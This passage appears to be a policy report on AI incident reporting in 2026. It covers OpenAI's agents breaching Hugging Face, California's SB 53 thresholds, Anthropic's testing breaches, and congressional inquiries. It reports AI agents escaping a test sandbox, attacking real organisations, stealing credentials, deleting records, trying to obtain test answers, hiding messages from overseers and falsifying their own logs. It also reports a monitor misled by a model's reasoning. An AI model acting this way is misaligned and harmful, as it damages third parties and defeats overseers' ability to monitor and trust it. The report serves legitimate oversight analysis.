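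The FSB cannot set conditions for a release itself, so Bailey asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models as a priority. Many countries still had no rules for deploying advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. The FSB would look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

The main product of that mandate was a set of sound practices for adopting AI, which the G20's American presidency had requested. The FSB published a draft in June. In a statement issued with the draft (FSB, 2026), Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, who led the work, said that recent frontier models showed how quickly the technology was changing. The final version appeared on 15 October. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), four of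 the practices cover governance and eight cover managing a system from its introduction to its retirement.

A bank that follows them will probably run its own AI systems more safely, but they do not ask developers to tell anyone about a dangerous capability or an incident. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, a June 2026 paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, at least addressed some of its recommendations to frontier AI developers as well as to supervisors and industry.

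In October, the FSB kept the safe adoption of AI on its agenda for the following year (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). In November, it included AI among its priorities for 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). It will publish the finished work programme early in 2027.

### Whether financial supervisors should hear first

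AI developers have good reason to tell financial supervisors early. A failure at one bank or payment system can spread to others within hours, and much of the industry's software is old and hard to patch. Supervisors also know whom to contact and already receive confidential information about each bank's defences. Banks already have to report serious cyber incidents to them, and the FSB has designed a common format for these reports. Few other industries have an authority that can both keep information confidential and tell every large firm to act on it.

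But finance depends on other industries. Bailey's letter named energy and telecoms as sectors whose weaknesses could become a problem for financial stability. A warning that reached only bank supervisors would leave power companies exposed, along with the banks that depend on them.

Access was also uneven from the start. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) described invitation-only access for a small group of American firms. JPMorganChase could run Mythos on its own systems, while most of the world's bank supervisors could not run it. A supervisor can learn from a briefing that such a tool exists, but cannot check a bank's software without access to the tool. The IMF warned that attackers might turn to emerging and developing countries with weaker defences, and many of those countries have no seat on the FSB.

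Anthropic did not control access to the model alone, because in May it had agreed to a White House request not to distribute it more widely. Bailey accepted that some restriction was sensible given what attackers could do with the model. Access then widened, with some large Japanese banks receiving it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. By then, the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals.

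A supervisor that only receives a briefing must also rely on the developer's account. The 23,019 flaws, for example, are candidates, and some may turn out to be harmless or mistaken. Some experts thought Mythos mainly amplified familiar problems such as weak passwords and unpatched systems. A central bank has few people who can judge whether those experts are right, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer.

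Britain had a partial remedy in its AI Security Institute, which had been able to use Mythos before its release, according to a government minister who spoke in the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute could therefore test the model, and the Bank of England could draw on its findings. This seems better than briefing financial supervisors first, because a technical body can check the developer's claims before each sector's supervisor works out what they mean for the firms it oversees. Countries without such an institute have to rely on another country's results or on the developer's own claims.

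Even a good briefing goes out of date quickly. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that something more powerful replaces a frontier model within two or three months. By October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1. The company had no duty to brief the FSB again when its models improved, or to tell it if an unauthorised group gained access again.

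## OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the state laws that did not require a report

In July 2026, three months after Anthropic warned about what its Mythos model might be able to do, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability, apparently to find the answers to the test. California law already required frontier developers to report certain incidents, but a state official told legislators in August that the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold.

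### From detection to disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the agents had reached no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with tests of hacking ability. By the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

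On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The company wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face did not name a culprit, so for the next five days other companies had no public reason to rule out a criminal group or a foreign state.

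OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, it called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and offered preliminary findings to help defenders. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. This does not establish whether OpenAI told any authority before it told the public. The company published its full account on 26 August, attributing the breach mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

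At most twelve days passed between the first recorded action and OpenAI's announcement, compared with the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI deserves little of the credit for this speed, because the victim notified the developer, when it would normally be the other way around. OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. Hugging Face is a technology company with good logs and its own security staff. A smaller victim might not have noticed the attack or known whom to call.

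### Signs in May and the limits of the outside review

OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, but the testing continued. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the site that the company seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite the warning signs.

The state's complaint similarly alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. If OpenAI missed the signs, its monitoring was poor, and a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have started. If its staff saw the signs and carried on, the deadline might have started weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, provided that the earlier events were reportable.

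An outside review could have settled this, but OpenAI limited it. The company gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, which published their findings in late August. Their review covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

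The reviewers still published facts that embarrassed OpenAI, including that the agents had left hidden messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the messages, and 700 joined the attack. The review is useful evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's managers knew or when. OpenAI did not have to admit any reviewers, and auditors who depend on a developer's invitation have reason to be accommodating. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

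### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

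All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15 days run from discovery in the enacted text, although a California Assembly committee analysis describes them as running from the incident itself. OpenAI had discovered the breach by 21 July, so if the law had required a report, it would have been due by 5 August.

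The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but does not have to. The statute does not require the developer to notify the victim, and does not give Cal OES any power to demand more details. OpenAI's public post of 21 July probably contained about as much information as a minimal statutory report would have.

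Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could presumably have used it, but Cal OES has to review only developers' reports and may choose whether to read the rest.

#### Internal use and confidentiality

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This duty is closer to what went wrong at OpenAI, because the models in the breach included one that OpenAI had not released. A good summary in the spring might have alerted the state to the danger.

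However, a summary can only cover risks that the company has assessed. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, point out that a company has an incentive to skip or weaken assessments that trigger reporting if the law sets no minimum standard for them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage risks from internal use, but largely lets them choose the method.

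The public cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through California's public-records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision that allows this does not mention the summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to see them. The summaries are therefore less likely than incident reports to reach a federal agency, although they may contain the best early evidence about unreleased models.

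From 2027, Cal OES must also send the governor and the Legislature an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are few frontier developers, so Cal OES may have to leave out a lot of detail to avoid revealing which company each incident concerns.

#### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but are not subject to this penalty. Large developers can also be penalized for breaking their own published safety framework or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

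SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

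These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice strange activity in May might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply. The whistleblower chapter also defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the reporting chapter does. It includes the theft of a model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training, if the theft damages property, while the reporting chapter includes such a theft only if it causes death or bodily injury.

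Under SB 53, Cal OES can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. A developer that does so violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 could in principle become enforceable against developers that opted in, but only if Cal OES judged its standards strict enough.

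### Applying the definition to the breach

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. The table compares them with the known facts of the breach.

| Category | What happened in the breach | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported tampering with weights, or theft of them | The tampering or theft, and any injury |
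| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | An unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control | Any injury |
| Deception by a frontier model against its developer | Arguably, deception that undermined monitoring | Clear evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk |

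OpenAI's agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the statute's list of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic. But the breach caused far less damage than the statute requires for that category, and a fall in a company's share price does not count toward the total.

The remaining category is deception, the only one that does not require anybody to be hurt. KQED overlooked it when it described the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. An incident qualifies only if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must also do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

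#### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the condition on deception, because they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. They also considered a more innocent explanation, that the agents were simply using every available means to solve the task. Public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

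A month later METR and Redwood Research reported the falsified logs, which makes the case for deception considerably stronger. Developers use logs to monitor their agents, and an agent that falsifies them makes that monitoring less reliable. However, the statute does not define "deceptive techniques", and a company could argue that the term requires intent and that software has none. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to words such as "rogue" on related grounds in July. She argued that people were confusing autonomy with faulty reward functions in a system that was carrying out its assigned task, Common Dreams reported.

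The legal argument probably does not depend on the agents' inner states. A regulator mainly needs to know whether the developer can trust its own records, and false entries make those records less reliable whatever produced them.

#### Whether the test excluded the breach

The agents broke out during an evaluation. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena observe that, as far as they knew, the test was not designed to produce an attack on a real company.

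On their reading, a developer does not have to report that a model lied to it in a test designed to see whether it would, but may have to report deception it discovers while testing something else. This seems right, because only the unexpected result shows how the model behaves when nobody has set out to provoke it.

#### Whether the breach showed greater catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking ability increases the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. The breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, and they judged it far from an event that might kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property.

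One could also argue that the breach did increase the risk, because it showed that hundreds of agents could work together against a live company for days without their developer's knowledge. If they had entered the systems of a hospital or a power company, the damage might have been much worse. But the statute does not specify what the risk must have increased from or how to measure it, so competent lawyers could disagree about whether the breach met the test.

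That is a serious defect in a reporting rule, because the developer has to apply it first. A company that decides an event does not qualify does not have to file anything or give the state its reasons. Cal OES then cannot tell whether the company had no incidents that month or chose not to report a doubtful one. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about timing. An authority may need a report to work out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but under SB 53 someone must establish both before the duty to report arises.

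### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 would not have required a report of the breach either. According to Arnold and Llerena, both define a critical safety incident exactly as California's law does. New York's original proposal was broader. In September 2025, ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* described it as requiring reports of potential serious harm even before an incident occurred. New York then adopted California's narrower definition.

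New York's law sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it could not have applied to the breach because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A shorter deadline also makes no difference if an event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

Identical definitions let developers assess each event once instead of running several legal tests, but they also mean that any gap in the wording exists in all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among other state efforts to regulate frontier models, and legislators there may copy the same wording. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* noted in September 2026 that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents when they happen.

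### The August hearing in Sacramento

The California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August, the same day House Democrats in Washington wrote to OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told members that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Snow's conclusion was defensible on what the public knew that day, before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the falsified logs and before OpenAI gave its full account. The deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a duty to report arguably arose later, when OpenAI learned facts that brought the breach within the deception category. A court might reject that argument by finding that the breach did not demonstrate enough additional risk, but the question was more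 open after August than Snow's answer suggested.

A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible in principle, because an agency that received reports of every stolen laptop and phishing email would struggle to find the important ones. But this breach was unusual because the developer's own models carried out the attack. The state could require companies to report control incidents like this one without requiring them to report ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

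Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The confidentiality rules make compliance hard for outsiders to check. Cal OES does not have to produce its first annual summary until 2027, and until then the public cannot tell whether developers have filed many reports or none.

### Whether the vetoed bill would have applied

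State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first tried to pass a stricter law. His SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of leading developers and a way to shut down their models. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress wrote to him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

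After the breach, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it because the bill had several ways for an event to become reportable. The bill's text partly supports him. It would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, even if no one was injured. These incidents could include a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls.

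But an incident under SB 1047 also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued, much as under SB 53, that a break-in with limited damage had not shown any such increase. Unlike under SB 53, it could not also have argued about the meaning of deception. Wiener's claim is therefore plausible, and his bill would have made a report more likely, but not certain.

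The audits might have mattered more than the reporting rule. Calvin argued that mandatory audits and further safety duties could have helped prevent incidents of this kind. Auditors with a legal right of access might not have had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could examine. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether auditors would have looked at the right systems in May. Ro Khanna, one of two members of Congress who told Mission Local they did not regret opposing SB 1047, still thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

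Wiener had spoken more favorably of his own law in July, when he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished. By the time he spoke to Mission Local, he was running for Congress partly on AI safety, and a claim that events had vindicated his earlier bill suited his campaign. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also changed its position and publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened. In September it published its own policy for disclosing such incidents.

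### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State attorneys general could question OpenAI about the breach without SB 53. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama's attorney general, whose state had joined the coalition, announced a subpoena three weeks later in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

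California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. At the start of October he subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta also invited anyone with information about similar incidents to contact his department.

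According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK. The 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and some may have been minor. But neither Cal OES nor the public could have estimated the number from the reports that SB 53 required.

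Bonta was still dissatisfied with the answers. In his complaint, he alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power had trouble reconstructing events that a good incident report would have described at the time.

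On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He accuses the company of misleading consumers about the safety of its testing, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance. He wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant and a court order to make the testing safe. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but the total under the Unfair Competition Law depends on how many violations the state can prove.

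OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the breach, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested either side's account.

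A lawsuit can compel documents and sworn testimony that a 15-day report would not contain. But this one was filed four months after the breach, and it may discourage other developers from volunteering information. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but includes no safe harbour for the companies that file them.

### Proposals to widen the duty

The Legislature has not amended SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident since the breach. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But while the law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, it does not require this for the definition of a critical safety incident. It also does not allow Cal OES to change that definition by regulation.

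Newsom therefore issued an executive order on 18 September telling state agencies to consult experts on changes to the law, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies were to consider defining critical safety incidents to include loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", Random Lengths News reported. By asking them to consider this, Newsom effectively acknowledged that the existing definition did not clearly cover such incidents.

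The state released the resulting recommendations in November. They include wider incident reporting and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters reported that the experts would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The recommendations are not binding and need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

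The shorter deadline alone would have achieved little in July, because OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and a confidential report within 48 hours of discovery might have reached the state only slightly earlier, if at all. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time for many events, including ones like this breach, so that engineers can deal with the problem first. They suggest the law could require a simple notice at once and a fuller account later where a quick report would interfere with that work. That seems better than requiring a complete report in two days, when the company may not yet know what happened.

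They also propose a different test for what developers must report. Developers would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted, as well as information likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. The breach would clearly have met this test. The test is unclear in borderline cases, so they would let an agency refine it through detailed rules. They would also give authorities the power to investigate, which might have answered the question about May.

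In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report released shortly before the state's recommendations, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine how California should put SB 53 into practice. They describe the law as an attempt to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. The law lets companies design their own precautions and relies on public bodies to check their claims. They expect some early choices to shape the system for years, including how the state sorts and prioritises information about incidents, and they conclude that California must ensure that it receives enough information about serious ones.

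By that standard, SB 53 performed poorly in July, even if OpenAI fully complied with it. The state learned about an important event from two companies' public announcements, and about most of the others from a subpoena. The Carnegie group knows the subject well, but several of its members have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one writer now at Cal OES, another at Anthropic and an adviser at OpenAI.

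Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

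## Anthropic's testing breaches and the questions from Congress

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events and found three. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Eleven days later, a group of House Democrats sent the company a long list of questions, which it had no legal obligation to answer.

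### The July review

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Irregular, a security company, had built the tests to measure hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model took login credentials and got into a database of live records. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.

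The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by Friday, and it notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July. For the earliest incident, slow detection again accounted for nearly all of the delay, taking about three months, while notification took three days, including a weekend.

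When Anthropic published its report in July, it had managed to reach only two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, whereas Hugging Face had detected OpenAI's agents itself. The two organisations Anthropic reached might never have learned of the break-ins if it had not looked for them, which it did only because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic also told the registry that had distributed the malicious software. The report does not mention notifying any government agency or the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the software, although Anthropic wrote in September that it had notified all affected parties.

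It is debatable whether these were control incidents, because Anthropic had told the models to attack a fictional company without specifying in any prompt which real systems were off limits. A lawyer could argue that the models broke no limit, even though the attacks had real victims, because the only limit they were given was a false statement that they had no internet access. Anthropic has since asked its outside testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which would also make future incidents easier to classify.

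### The fourth incident and the revised explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, so the company was mainly blaming the test setup. It reasoned that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Press reports such as CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* repeated this explanation.

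A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' own behaviour. In September, it published a fuller assessment that named two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task.

Anthropic's researchers re-ran the models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5, which had published the malicious software, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model may have stopped in the original incident by luck, because it continued in most of the re-runs. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

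Anthropic's description of the damage also changed. In July, it wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An authority that had filed the July account and closed the case would have had the wrong cause and an incomplete list of harms. Anthropic attributed its early errors to wanting to disclose quickly. That is a fair excuse for a first report, but also a good reason to require a follow-up, and California's law does not require one.

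The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had missed it because the AI agents Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, the outside research group that had also examined OpenAI's breach.

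Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity, which is reassuring, although a model did most of the reading. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

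METR now has an agreement to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as interviews in which employees may share confidential information. The terms are wider than those OpenAI allowed, but METR still depends on the developer's consent.

### Casar's letter of 10 August

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 21 colleagues in writing to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked 17 questions, most of them in several parts, requested that the company release its logs publicly, and set a deadline of 24 August. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). As a member of the minority, however, he had no subpoena power.

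The members asked how often in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government body, an affected party or the public. They also asked for its internal rules on when to tell the authorities, and whether it had shared information about the July incidents with any authority. They challenged the "operational failure" explanation, citing Anthropic's own research, which had found that models often omit the real reasons for their behaviour from their written reasoning.

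The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, had publicly disclosed one of the cases in the letter on 4 August. It reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" in his follow-up of 2 September and listed what was missing. The table compares his account of the reply with what Anthropic published later that month.

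| Request | Reply of 24 August, according to Casar | September assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Release the logs | Not released | One transcript, from the Mythos 5 incident |
| Give a timeline | Earliest incident in April, review from 23 July | Added the January incident |
| State whether there were other incidents | No confirmation that the three were the only ones | A fourth incident and a much wider search |
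| Support the claim that the models thought they were in a simulation | Mentioned follow-up experiments, with few results | Gave results and revised the claim |
| Explain how a model tried to obtain money | Not fully answered | It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency |
| Count the past year's events and state which ones any government body, victim or the public had heard about | Not addressed | No total |
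| Describe the rules for telling managers, victims and the government | Not fully answered | Promised criteria for what it will publish |
| Guarantee that this will not happen again | No commitment | New tests and monitoring, but no guarantee |

Anthropic had withheld most of the logs, writing in July that it could not yet release more transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. That concern is reasonable, since the logs show how a model got into a real company's systems. A committee could have received them in closed session, but Casar had asked for public release and could not offer a closed session.

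The same reason does not explain why Anthropic left out the number of earlier events or the names of any agencies it had told, and Casar mentioned no other reason in his follow-up. A complete count may have been hard to produce in two weeks, because the question covered everything from a serious break-in to an agent changing its own permissions, and Anthropic runs agents on a very large scale. But the company could have given the number of events it already knew about. If it had named an agency, members of Congress could have asked that agency what it did with the information.

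Casar was not entirely fair either. He criticised Anthropic for not explaining which models, dates and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, although his first letter had not asked for this. No developer could honestly guarantee that an incident will never recur. He was more justified in asking whether the three incidents were the only ones, because there was a fourth. Anthropic has not said when in August it discovered the overlooked transcripts, so it is unclear whether it knew about the fourth incident when it replied to him.

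Casar asked for full answers by 15 September. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the second letter, although it answered several of his questions in its September assessment. The letters may have encouraged Anthropic to publish more, but it had announced plans for an outside review before the first letter arrived.

OpenAI responded in much the same way to a similar letter from 29 members. It replied on 31 August, a week late, and referred them to a conference talk, a blog post and reports that were already public. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released its logs and had not named in its reply any law enforcement or other government agency it had informed, although it had said in July that it was in contact with such agencies. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not count or describe them.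 California's attorney general, whose investigation was backed by subpoenas, later obtained a count.

### Other letters and the Senate investigation

On the day of Casar's first letters, 19 House members asked the Republican Speaker to arrange open hearings with Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Speaker's spokesman had not responded to requests for comment when MeriTalk reported on the letter. Reuters reported that the Trump administration had said very little publicly about the incidents.

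In September three House Democrats, Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. They asked each company to provide, by 2 October, a complete inventory of its models' attempts to get into outside systems and an account of its safeguards. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported that the members cited OpenAI's late notice of a breach at an Australian government health portal.

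This request was better than Casar's in that it asked all the main developers for the same information, so a company that had disclosed a lot would not look worse than one that had kept quiet. But the three members could not compel an answer, and none of the five companies appears to have published an inventory in response.

Senators from both parties made separate inquiries. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and other incidents of models "going rogue". The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Van Hollen was asking as an individual senator, but his request was sensible because those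 agencies have technical staff who could use the data.

Hawley had more leverage because he chairs a subcommittee. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* places the inquiry in a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Because this is the disaster management subcommittee rather than the investigations subcommittee, Hawley could probably compel OpenAI to answer only with support from the other party, which he might well have obtained on this subject. OpenAI immediately responded to both senators with a press statement saying it had already investigated the breach and published a detailed report. There has been no public sign of a subpoena since.

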